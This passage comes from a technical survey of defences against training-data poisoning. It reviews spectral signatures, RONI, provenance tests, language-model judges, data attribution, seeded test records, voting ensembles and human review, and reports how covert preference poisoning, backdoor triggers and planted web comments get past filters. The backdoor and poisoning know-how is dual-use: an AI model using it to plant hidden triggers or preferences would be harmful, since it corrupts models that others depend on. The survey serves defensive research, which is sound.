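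score = ((*r* − *m*) · *v*)²

Suppose the clean records have a variance of 1 in every direction, and 5% of the records are poisoned and lie 12 units away. If a share *ε* of the records is poisoned and lies at a distance *d*, it adds *ε* × (1 − *ε*) × *d*² to the variance along the line between the two groups. Here it adds about 6.8, so the variance is 7.8 in this direction and still 1 in the others. A typical poisoned record then scores about 130 and a typical clean one about 1.4.

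Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They added backdoors that made the network misclassify pictures containing a small mark. The table shows five of their tests, each with 250 poisoned pictures.

| Class the backdoor points to | Attack success before removal | Poisoned pictures left | Attack success after retraining | Same error in a clean network |
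|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Deer | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 92% and 93%. The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class of pets, which made the clean pictures more varied. It failed when they applied it directly to the pixels. The trained network seems to amplify the mark because the mark predicts the false label so well.

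The method needs no clean data, but the developer has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned records and train the model twice. It also discards many good records. As published, it removes one and a half times the limit from each class, so with a limit of 250 and ten classes, it removes 375 pictures per class, or 3,750 in total. At most 250 of these are poisoned, so its precision is at most 6.7%.

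The biggest problem for web-scale data is that the signal fades as poison becomes rarer. In the example above, if the poisoned share falls from 5% to 0.01%, the poison adds only 0.014 to the variance, and the filter may choose a direction that reflects some harmless difference. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

*d*² ≥ 6*σ*² / *ε*

where *σ*² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. At a 5% share, this requires a distance of about 11*σ*. At one record in a million, it requires about 2,450*σ*. The method can succeed at shorter distances, but this proof gives little reassurance about a few hundred poisoned documents among billions.

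### Reject on Negative Impact

A developer can also directly measure a record's effect on the model. Suppose a spam filter classifies 950 of 1,000 test messages correctly. The developer adds one candidate record to its training set, retrains it, and finds that it now classifies only 930 correctly. The developer rejects the record because the filter did worse with it.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues introduced this method as Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) in their 2008 paper *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They drew 20 messages for training and 50 for testing, trained SpamBayes with and without the candidate message, and averaged the change in test results over five draws. The small training sets made each candidate's effect easier to detect. One message is about 5% of a set of 20 but only 0.01% of a set of 10,000, where its effect would usually be too small to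 distinguish from noise.

One experiment tested 120 ordinary spam messages and seven kinds of dictionary attack on SpamBayes, with 15 repetitions of each. About 25 of the 50 test messages were legitimate. Every dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages that SpamBayes recognised by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between those values caught all the attack messages without rejecting any ordinary spam. Rejecting every record with a negative effect would also have removed some ordinary spam, so the threshold has to allow for the harm that normal records do in such small training sets.

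RONI requires test messages with reliable labels and a separate training run for each candidate in each draw. With 10,000 candidates and five draws, that is 50,000 short runs. This is manageable for SpamBayes, which mostly counts words, but takes far too much compute for a language model.

A backdoor record passes the test because the test messages don't contain the trigger. The figures below are invented. They assume that one record is enough to plant the backdoor, which makes detection easier than it would be in practice.

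| Record added | Ordinary test messages right | Spam with the trigger caught | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 of 1,000 | 95 of 100 | None needed |
| Dictionary attack message | 930 of 1,000 | 97 of 100 | Reject |
| Backdoor record | 950 of 1,000 | 5 of 100 | Accept |

The developer sees only the ordinary test results, which are the same with and without the backdoor. Testing the filter on spam that contains the trigger would expose the backdoor, but the developer would have to know the trigger first. Similarly, RONI failed against Nelson's targeted attack, which blocked a particular future email, because that email was not among the test messages.

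A poisoned model may even score better than a clean one on tests of ordinary performance. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on models trained on computer code could mislead developers into preferring the poisoned version. Every attack tested could reach a 100% success rate with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

### Testing all the records from one source

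One poisoned record may have too little effect for RONI to detect, even if a hundred of them would ruin the model. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposes testing records in groups. The method uses provenance to group records likely to be good or bad together, such as those from one sensor, user account or version of a device's software. It assumes that the attacker controls only some of the sources and can't falsify the provenance data.

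In the partly trusted version, the developer has some records known to be clean and keeps them for testing. The developer trains one model on all the untrusted data and another without one source's records, then compares their accuracy on the clean records. If the model without the source does better, the developer removes that source, then moves on to the next. This takes one comparison per source rather than one per record, so 1,000 records from 10 devices need only 10 comparisons.

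In the fully untrusted version, the developer has no clean test set, so they randomly split each source's records evenly between a training set and an evaluation set. When testing a source, they leave its records out of both the filtered training set and the evaluation set. Otherwise, poisoned records would be used to evaluate their own source.

A small simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues shows how poisoned evaluation data can hide the benefit of cleaning the training data. They mixed 200 legitimate data points with poison that moved a classifier's dividing line from near 0, where it belonged, to 2.84. Removing the poison from the training half moved the line back to −0.20, but accuracy on the evaluation half fell from 82% to 78% because the poisoned records there had false labels that the corrected model no longer matched. When the researchers removed the poisoned source's data from the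 evaluation half too, accuracy rose to 93%, and the method identified the source as compromised.

They tested the partly trusted version more thoroughly on simulated devices that contributed data to a simple two-class model. They compared it with a calibrated version of RONI that used a trusted set of the same size. The table gives average accuracy in percent, and guessing would score about 50%.

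| Records per device | Devices compromised | No poison | No defence | Calibrated RONI | Group test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 87.3 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 80.2 |
| 10 | 30% | 88.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.5 |
| 50 | 10% | 93.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 |
| 50 | 30% | 92.6 | 50.2 | 50.6 | 73.0 |
| 70 | 10% | 92.9 | 87.8 | 90.1 | 88.0 |
| 70 | 30% | 93.0 | 51.0 | 52.2 | 72.8 |

The group test did much better than RONI when 30% of the devices were compromised. But with 50 records per device and only 10% compromised, it did worse than no defence. A false positive discards a whole device's data, and the test removes a device whenever excluding its data improves accuracy, however slightly. Chance variation probably led it to discard some honest devices. Requiring a minimum improvement would reduce this risk but let weaker poison through.

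The size of the trusted set mattered too. In one experiment, the group test needed at least 120 trusted records to do better than no defence, and about 280 to come close to the accuracy of a model trained without poison. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, 90 trusted records were enough for a large improvement.

These experiments assumed that compromised devices sent only poison and honest ones sent none. An attacker who mixes good and bad records, or spreads the poison over many accounts, would be harder to catch. The attacks also aimed to lower general accuracy. A backdoor can still go undetected because it may not affect accuracy on the trusted set. The evidence for the fully untrusted version is weaker, since Baracaldo and colleagues showed it only in the small simulation and left fuller tests for later.

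The method suits a mail service that can group reports by account and retrain its spam filter with little compute. A language model developer who treated every website as a source would need at least one training run per site, which could mean millions of runs.

### Screening language model data

Recent experiments on language models mostly use fine-tuning data, which is small enough for a developer to check every record. Many also use a separate language model, called a judge, to read each record and flag any that look suspicious.

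*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on five sets of instruction-tuning data, which consists of requests and model answers. One was a standard backdoor dataset with a conspicuous trigger word, and the other four were covert. The covert records were short, ordinary answers from a model that had been told to favour a subject such as the United Kingdom, and all recognisable references to the subject had been filtered out. The table shows the share of records that two detectors flagged.

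| Data | What the detector had to go on | Unusual word frequencies | Language model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard backdoor | No details of the attack | 100% | 100% |
| Covert poison | No details of the attack | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Covert poison | Details of the attack or a clean copy of the data | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |
| Clean data | No details of the attack | 3.6% | 7.8% |

Both detectors caught every record with the conspicuous trigger. On covertly poisoned records, they did little better than flagging at random, and the judge flagged clean data more often than poisoned data when it wasn't told the target or the method. Telling it both barely helped. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on data filtered by the informed judge, still named the favoured subject in 22% to 66% of answers to questions about its favourites, compared with 33% to 80% when the researchers instead removed a random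 tenth of the data.

Knowing the attack does help when the text contains detectable signs of it. In another test, the researchers gave a stronger judge the codebook for a set of answers with hidden meanings. The judge removed all 1,035 coded answers and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

Spectral signatures and three related methods also failed to stop the covert attack, but the experiment didn't test them under the conditions they were designed for. Unless the researchers stated otherwise, every record in the covert datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. The researchers also took the representations from a general-purpose text model, whereas Tran and colleagues had used the network trained on the poison, which amplified the signal. The experiment still shows that a developer can't rely on these methods when one untrustworthy supplier provides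 a whole dataset.

Draganov and colleagues also found that the effect of their attack depended on the share of poisoned records, unlike the effect of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean records was as harmful as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Adding clean data from other sources should therefore weaken this attack, even though no detector found it.

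*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with a more realistic share of poison, 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples. The poisoned examples were normal-looking questions and answers on the same subject. The researchers set their anomaly detectors to flag 2% of the records, and also asked a judge to rate each record for relevance, safety and privacy. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, although flagging 2% at random would have caught about two.

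Ordinary quality filters can catch crude poisoned examples. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier rated every poisoned record in a pretraining experiment as low quality. The researchers had not tried to disguise the records, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier would rate fluent poisoned text.

*GradSentry* (2026) looks for poison by scoring each fine-tuning record on the entropy of its gradient, a measure of how evenly the record's influence is spread over different directions. This could reveal a record that reads normally but trains the model in an unusual way. The method takes more computation than scanning the text because the developer has to calculate a gradient for every record.

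### Tracing a behaviour back to its records

If a trained model misbehaves, the developer can use that behavior to search for the poisoned records that caused it. The search comes too late for the first training run, but the developer can clean the data before the next one.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests ways to trace a backdoor to the training examples that caused it, using 5,000 instruction examples, 5% of them poisoned. The researchers took a prompt that triggered the bad behaviour and ranked the examples by how likely they were to have caused it. Their method, which combines representations and gradients, ranked almost all the poisoned examples above the clean ones. Methods based on gradients alone did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. Ranking the examples this way requires a prompt that triggers the backdoor, and a developer may never come across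 one in ordinary testing.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, applied a similar idea to the real preference pairs used to post-train OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute. They found that the model would comply with some dangerous requests if the user added harmless formatting instructions. This behaviour arose by accident, from pairs in which the wrong answer was marked as better.

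To find those pairs, the researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between good and bad answers to test prompts. They made the same measurement for each training pair and ranked the pairs by similarity. They then retrained the model on altered data to check that the highest-ranked pairs were responsible. Removing these pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78%. The method outperformed a language model judge and gradient-based tracing at less than a tenth of the cost, not counting the initial training.

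Xiao and Aranguri also grouped training pairs and behaviours that went together, which can reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for. But this only works if the behaviour appears in at least some of the model's answers, and behaviour caused by a backdoor with a rare trigger may not appear in any.

### The missing evidence at full scale

None of these experiments measured how many poisoned documents a detector finds in a pretraining set of billions. The instruction data in *Phantom Transfer* came from a collection of 52,000 examples, and CIFAR-10 is about the same size. Web text lacks the class labels that the older methods use, and retraining a large model for each record or source is infeasible.

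Language model judges and classifiers can run on far more text, but poison is so rare that, again, nearly all the documents they flag will be clean. Draganov's judge flagged 6% of clean documents in the standard backdoor test. At that rate, a judge would flag about 189 million of the 3.15 billion web documents in the final *Olmo 3* mix to catch a few hundred poisoned ones.

Detection is more practical for fine-tuning data, where a developer can combine several methods and check the examples they flag. For pretraining data, a developer has no measured recall for the earlier calculation of how many poisoned documents will get through, and should not assume that these methods reach the 99% or more needed to defend against a large attack.

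## How attackers get past filters and how to test for it

A filter can catch every known kind of poisoned data in a test and still fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows or guesses which filter the developer uses and shapes the data to pass it. The developer therefore has to test the filter on records made to get past it.

### Records shaped to pass a filter

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five common filters this way. Two measured a record's distance from the average of its class, and a third measured its distance from its nearest neighbours. The fourth removed records with high loss, and the fifth removed records that did not fit the main directions in which the data varied.

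The researchers designed poisoned records that could pass all five filters. With the filters in place, adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% on emails from the company Enron. The error rate of a film review classifier rose from 12% to 29%. Older attacks, designed without filters in mind, failed against the same filters, so a developer who had tested only those attacks would have concluded that the filters worked.

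Poisoned records placed close together got past filters that judged a record by its neighbours. Filters that relied on a summary of the whole dataset, such as a class average, were harder to get past but still let some harmful records through. High loss was not a reliable sign of poison either. Koh and colleagues found that a model can become more vulnerable when a defender tightens the limit on how strongly it can respond to any single record.

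These tests were demanding because the attacker knew the training method, the clean training data and the test set. Real attackers rarely know all of this, but Koh and colleagues argue that a defence should hold even against one who does. They studied simple two-class models and attacks on general accuracy, and they note that some of the records might still look odd to a human expert.

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) studied a targeted attack on neural networks that is harder to defend against. They altered training pictures so slightly that the labels were still correct, to make the network misclassify one chosen picture. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, they altered 2,000 pictures, or 4% of the training set, and then removed the pictures whose representations looked most unusual. The table compares this filter with removing the same number of pictures at random, averaged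 over six runs.

| Share removed | Pictures removed | Poisoned pictures the filter caught | Poisoned pictures caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 248 | 200 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 467 | 400 |

When set to remove 10% of the pictures, the filter caught 12.4% of the poisoned ones, compared with 10% for random removal. It left about 1,750 poisoned pictures, and in the paper's other CIFAR-10 tests, 500 were enough for the attack to succeed about 90% of the time. Judging from these numbers, the filter was applied to a single class of 5,000 pictures, 40% of them poisoned. This is difficult for an outlier filter because so much poison changes what looks normal for the class.

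Geiping and colleagues also tried differentially private training, which limits each record's influence and adds random noise. Reducing the attack's success rate below 15% this way lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

Image filters have improved since then. Later methods by Yang and colleagues and by De Gaspari and colleagues both worked well in tests against subtly altered pictures. The near-random result in *Witches' Brew* therefore doesn't describe the best current image filters well, although developers should still test those filters against poison designed to pass them. In fine-tuning text, however, the covert records that Draganov and colleagues tested in 2026 still passed filters at nearly the same rate as clean records.

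### What an outsider can learn about a filter

If a developer publishes its filter code, anyone can run text through the same steps before posting it. Graf and colleagues point out that open projects such as Olmo reveal both their data sources and their tools. To see how much this helps an attacker, they had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using the published pipeline's results as feedback. The comments' survival rate did not rise significantly. The filters judge the whole page, so the wording of a short comment probably makes little difference. A filter that scored comments separately would give an attacker more useful feedback.

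Anyone can also search a released dataset to see which sites the developer kept and whether a particular text got in. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) searched OLMo 2's training data for the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of language models. They found exact matches for 24% of the questions, compared with 1% in the first OLMo's data. Some matches were false alarms, because a few questions consist only of stock phrases. A developer can search for known poison the same way.

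An attacker doesn't need the whole dataset. When Geiping and colleagues randomly removed 70% of the training images, poisoned ones included, their attack still worked in three of five runs. Knowing the type of model helped more. Poison prepared on one type of network succeeded in 45% of trials against the same type, but only 8% against a less similar one. The researchers found ways to narrow this gap, so keeping the model's design secret gives limited protection.

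Attackers can also learn from a deployed model. Someone who sends a message to their own account can see within minutes whether a spam filter blocked it. With a language model, months may pass between planting a text and the release of a model trained on it, which makes it much harder to improve an attack by trial and error. Even then, attackers can tell from the model's answers only whether the poison had an effect. If it had none, they can't tell which step removed it.

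Outside researchers can't check a filtering pipeline that its developer keeps secret. Graf and colleagues could measure what survived each stage only because the Allen Institute had published its tools. A developer can reasonably keep thresholds and test records private, but should evaluate the filter as if the attacker knew them.

### Following planted comments through a pipeline

Graf and colleagues call their method HalfLife. It estimates the probability that a planted text reaches the training set by multiplying the probabilities of passing each stage:

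P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Researchers replaced genuine comments in saved copies of web pages with questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools for Olmo 3.

| Stage | Share that passes this stage | Share of all sampled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
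| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

About 5.5% of the pages that reached the last three stages passed all of them. The paper's introduction gives the overall figure as 0.15%, but multiplying the rates for the separate stages gives about 0.13%. Pages with their original comments passed the filters slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the filters probably removed most pages because of the pages themselves.

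Outsiders can also use advertisements to put text on someone else's page, but the team found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl data. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the crawler saves a page before the advertisements load. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames, which are not included in the page's own text. A small share of the slots added text to the page, but none of it was written by advertisers. Developers therefore need to measure each route separately, because two routes that look equally open to an attacker can have very different results.

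Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives this step. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and trigger strings in 6.7%, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting removes most poison that looks artificial but leaves much of the poison that reads like an opinion.

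The 0.13% estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam controls, because the team simulated the insertions and didn't post on real websites. The filters came from a single open pipeline, and other developers' crawlers and filters may behave differently. The first stage also counts every page with comments, including those that require an account. In a larger count from the same crawl, only about 23% of pages with comments had a form that anyone could use without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the overall rate would fall to about 0.03%.

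Graf and colleagues then trained models on known amounts of poison to see how the surviving comments might affect a model. They measured how often a model preferred the company that the poison favoured, in pairs of sentences that were identical except for the names. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, poison making up 0.1% of the training tokens raised this rate by 19.0 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the difference was 2.6 points.

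The lower-dose results are less reassuring for anyone relying on a filter. With a hundredth as much poison, the amount a filter with 99% recall would leave, the shift before fine-tuning was still 11.2 points. After fine-tuning it was 2.3 points, almost the same as at the higher dose, although differences this small could be noise.

An attacker probably couldn't reach the highest dose by planting comments. If 0.13% of pages each contained one planted comment of about 50 tokens, and the average page had 500 tokens, the poison would make up about 0.013% of the data. To reach even that share, the attacker would have to plant a comment on every page in the crawl that has a comment section.

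### How recall changes the number of attempts

Graf and colleagues also turn the survival rate into an estimate of the attacker's workload. If an attacker wants *n* poisoned pages in the training set and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker needs about *n* / *p* attempts. Adding a filter with recall *r* changes this to

attempts needed = *n* / (*p* × (1 − *r*))

The table uses the 0.13% survival rate and a target of 250 pages, the number of documents that reliably planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

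| Recall of the added filter | Pages the attacker has to try |
|---|---|
| No added filter | About 190,000 |
| 90% | About 1.9 million |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 99.9% | About 190 million |

A filter with 99% recall makes the attack a hundred times as much work, but the attack can still succeed. The Common Crawl batches behind *Olmo 3* held about 2.4 billion documents each on average, so 19 million pages is less than 1% of a batch. However, the extra attempts give website owners and developers more chances to notice the attack. A campaign of that size needs many accounts or addresses and tends to repeat itself, which moderation tools and deduplication can detect.

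The starting figure of 250 may be too low for comments. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, more than 30 times the length of a planted comment. Neither team tested whether the effect depends on the total amount of poisoned text, but if it does, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments to match 250 of those documents.

More seriously, the formula gives every attempt the same independent chance of passing, although similar texts tend to pass or fail together. A filter adds no work for an attacker who finds a kind of text it always misses, so the recall in the formula should be measured against the most successful adaptive attack in testing.

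### Public calls to poison training data

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports on a growing online movement that openly encourages people to put bad information where AI companies will collect it. Some supporters want to flood the internet with misleading AI-generated text. Artists use a tool called Nightshade, often to protest against companies using their work without permission. It subtly alters pictures so that models have more trouble learning from them.

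The article is evidence that people intend to poison training data, but gives no example of a commercial model they have damaged. TechRadar notes that large companies filter their data heavily and suggests that the narrower datasets used to train systems in hospitals and banks may be easier targets.

A loose movement may also be poorly suited to planting backdoors, because a backdoor requires many records that pair the same trigger with the same response. People who each post a different falsehood won't produce those records. A group that agreed on a single claim might, but it would probably have to publish the claim to recruit others. Developers can watch for such appeals and add the material to their test sets.

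### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A planted comment contains the claim the attacker wants the model to learn, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and examined when it works.

The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, then trains on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student in some cases names the teacher's favourite much more often than it did before training. A content filter can't prevent this because the data contains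 no words about animals.

The effect depends on the fine-tuning method, the preference and the model. The experiments on open models used LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and that it vanished when they trained all the model's parameters. The add-on size that worked best differed between animals, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any size. Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

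The effect also depended on the surrounding text being similar in training and testing. In one test, a student trained on data from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training, when the conversation began with the same standing instructions as in training. Without those instructions, the figure was 12.9%.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a stable way of passing on behaviour. Their evidence for the open models they tested is strong, but the conditions under which the effect appeared aren't rare. Many developers use LoRA, and a company may well deploy a model with the same instructions it used in fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models that they trained through the company's service, whose training method OpenAI does not disclose.

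The original effect also seems to require a teacher and student that started from the same model. It almost disappeared when researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen on data from GPT-4o. The covert datasets from Draganov and colleagues avoid this limit by using ordinary short answers instead of numbers. Data from Google's Gemma 3 led Llama 3.1 to name Ronald Reagan in 74% of its answers to questions about its favourites, while a version trained on clean data never named him.

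Draganov and colleagues tried much stronger defences than a developer would normally have. They had another model reword every answer in the dataset, after which GPT-4.1 named the favoured subject 8–60% of the time, down from 33–80%. They also trained a classifier on real examples of the poison and used it to filter the data. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, this stopped the attack for one of four subjects, but the model still named the other three in 34–56% of answers.

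Questioning the finished model worked better in the simplest case. A judge model flagged a problem in every evaluation of a poisoned model, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean one. It did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. For data of this kind, the source is a better guide than the content. A developer who trains on another model's answers should record which model wrote them and who controlled its instructions, and should refuse datasets that lack this information.

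### Handling comments separately and comparing versions

Graf and colleagues suggest several changes to the pipeline but tested none of them. The most direct is to separate comments from the main text during extraction, then discard them or filter them by stricter rules. In the bicycle example, the hobbyist's article and the readers' comments would get separate scores, so a planted comment could no longer pass the filter because the article was good.

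This is practical because a few programs produce most comment sections. WordPress, a system for running websites, appeared on 85% of the pages with comments. Discarding all comments would lose genuine material, such as a reader's correction to the repair instructions, and informal writing that a model may rarely see elsewhere. Forums have no main text to separate because users write the whole page. A developer could instead give less weight to pages with forms that anyone can use without an account.

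A pipeline can also compare copies of the same page from different crawls and flag text that users added in between. Most new comments are genuine, so flagged text is better checked more closely than deleted. During deduplication, the *Olmo 3* team kept the most recent version from each group of near-copies, so if someone adds a comment to an old article, the pipeline may keep that version instead of the clean one. Comparing versions before deduplication would reveal the added comment, but the developer would have to store older copies for longer.

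Website owners can reduce planted comments by requiring accounts, limiting how often people can post and flagging repeated text. They already have a reason to do this because spam annoys their readers.

### Seeding harmless test records

A developer can't measure a filter's recall without knowing which records are bad, and nobody knows this for real web data. Seeding solves this problem by adding harmless records that behave like poison and tracking what happens to them.

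Godey and colleagues planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data of Gaperon, a family of French and English models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They added 25,600 records that taught the models to switch from English to French after one trigger, and another 25,600 that taught them to switch from English to German after a second trigger. Each record appeared only once in training. The researchers then tested the triggers on 1,000 new documents.

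| Model size (parameters) | Switched to French | Switched to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

This shows that a backdoor can take hold in training runs much longer than those in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But the team used about a hundred times as many poisoned records for each trigger, so the result can't confirm that 250 would be enough at this scale. It also measures only how well the models learned the backdoors, so whether a filter would have caught the records remains unknown. The team released the models so that others could test detection methods on backdoors with known triggers.

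To test a filter, the developer should add known poisoned records to the data before the first filtering step and count how many are left after each step. If none of 300 such records of one kind gets through, the developer can be about 95% confident that the filter catches at least 99% of records of that kind. The result doesn't extend to other kinds of poison, so each kind needs its own set of test records. At least one set should come from people who know the filter and have tried to get past it. To keep the test records out of training, the developer can run the test on a copy of the pipeline, or keep a list of the records and delete them before training.

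A developer may also want to know whether a model learns from the seeds that get past the filter. Invented facts can test this because a model can't have learned them anywhere else. Godey and colleagues added 130 made-up knowledge entries to Gaperon's data for this purpose but left the analysis for later work.

Gaperon tested four quality classifiers by hiding 35 public benchmark questions, with their answers, among 99,965 ordinary web documents and having each classifier rank all 100,000. The DCLM classifier placed every question from two of the three benchmarks in the top 5%. If a developer kept only the top 5% of documents, leaked questions like these would become about 20 times as common in the training data. Gaperon's own classifier, which learned from examples of generally good writing, did not noticeably favour the questions.

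Thirty-five questions are too few for precise estimates, but the method takes little compute because it requires no model training. Running it with seeded poison instead of the questions would show whether a quality filter lowers or raises the share of poison.

### Voting across separately trained models

All of these tests can miss an attack that nobody thought to try. Some defences instead come with a mathematical guarantee that holds for any attack using up to a certain number of poisoned records. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) describes one for classifiers. The developer

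1. calculates a hash of each training record and uses it to assign the record to one of *k* separate parts
2. trains one model on each part
3. has all *k* models classify each new input, and takes the answer with the most votes.

Each record is in only one part, so adding a poisoned record can affect only one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two votes. If the leading answer has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, then *m* poisoned records can't change the result as long as

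2*m* < *a* − *b*

Suppose a mail service trains 1,000 small spam filters, and 700 of them classify an invoice as legitimate while 300 classify it as spam. With a lead of 400 votes, the decision can't be changed by up to 199 poisoned records, whatever they contain. The guarantee covers only the effect of the poison, so if the models would have misclassified the invoice without it, the vote will still be wrong.

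*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also applies to backdoors planted through training data. This assumes that adding the trigger to an input wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

How many poisoned records the vote can withstand depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method guaranteed the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added records. On CIFAR-10, it guaranteed the result for that share against only nine added records. Each model is trained on a small fraction of the data, which makes it weaker. On harder pictures, the models' predictions differ more, so the winning answer has a smaller lead.

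*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) modifies the method by splitting the data more finely and giving each small part to several models. If the unproven conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, both versions come within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee when they train each model in the most data-efficient way. There may therefore be little room for further improvement.

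The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that voting methods assume poisoned records are a small share of the training set. The guarantee described above also requires many models. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 models, and all of them would have to agree on the answer. Dividing 10 trillion tokens among 501 models leaves about 20 billion each, which suits a model with 1 billion parameters by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would have hundreds of weak models instead of one very capable one, and would have to run all of them for every answer.

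Voting is also harder to apply to language models, because two models rarely write the same sentence and there may be no majority to count. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) calls voting methods "fundamentally ill-equipped" for generating text. It proposes a narrower guarantee, which gives the smallest number of poisoned records that could produce a particular harmful output. For now, voting is most practical for systems such as spam filters, which choose between a few labels and take little compute to train many times.

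## Human review of removed and accepted data

Seeded records test a filter on data the developer already knows is bad. To find out how the filter treats everything else, people have to read some of the real data. They can read only a tiny part of a web-scale dataset, so the developer has to choose that part carefully.

| What people check | What they can find | What the developer can then change |
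|---|---|---|
| Removed records | Good records that the filter took out, and kinds of writing it removes too often | The blocklist or the classifier's training examples |
| Accepted records | Bad records that the filter missed | The filter or its threshold |
| Records that score near the threshold | Cases that the policy doesn't settle | The wording of the policy |
| Records from new sources | Faults that the developer didn't expect from the source | The source's trust grade |
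| The written policy | Rules that remove the wrong things even when the filter follows them exactly | The policy itself |

The policy is the easiest of these to neglect. The C4 blocklist worked as designed when it discarded every page with a listed word, so reviewers who checked only whether each removal followed the rule would have approved every removal. Reviewers therefore need a way to report removals that follow the policy but still seem wrong.

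### Sampling by source and score

A random sample of the accepted set consists mostly of easy cases from the largest sources. Reviewers learn more if the developer groups the accepted records by source and score and gives them a fixed number from each group to read. The figures below are invented.

| Part of the accepted set | Documents | Documents read | Bad ones found | Estimated bad documents |
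|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted sources, low scores | 7,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 7,000 |
| Less trusted sources, low scores | 2,500,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 10,000 |
| Scores just below the threshold, any source | 500,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 30,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 3,000 | 65 | 47,000 |

The developer estimates the total number of bad documents by multiplying each group's share of bad documents by the group's size and adding the results. This gives 47,000 bad documents, or 0.47% of the accepted set. Dividing the 65 bad documents found by the 3,000 read would give 2.2%, which is far too high because a third of the documents read were borderline, while borderline documents make up only 5% of the set.

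The developer can then estimate the filter's recall. Suppose the filter removed 100,000 documents, and reviewers judge 600 of a random sample of 1,000 to be bad. The filter's precision is about 60%, so it caught about 60,000 bad documents. It missed about 47,000, so its recall is 60,000 / 107,000, or 56%. This estimate is rough because finding one bad document in 1,000 is consistent with a true rate of nearly 0.6%, and at that rate the largest group would contain about 39,000 bad documents instead of 7,000.

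### An audit of web text in many languages

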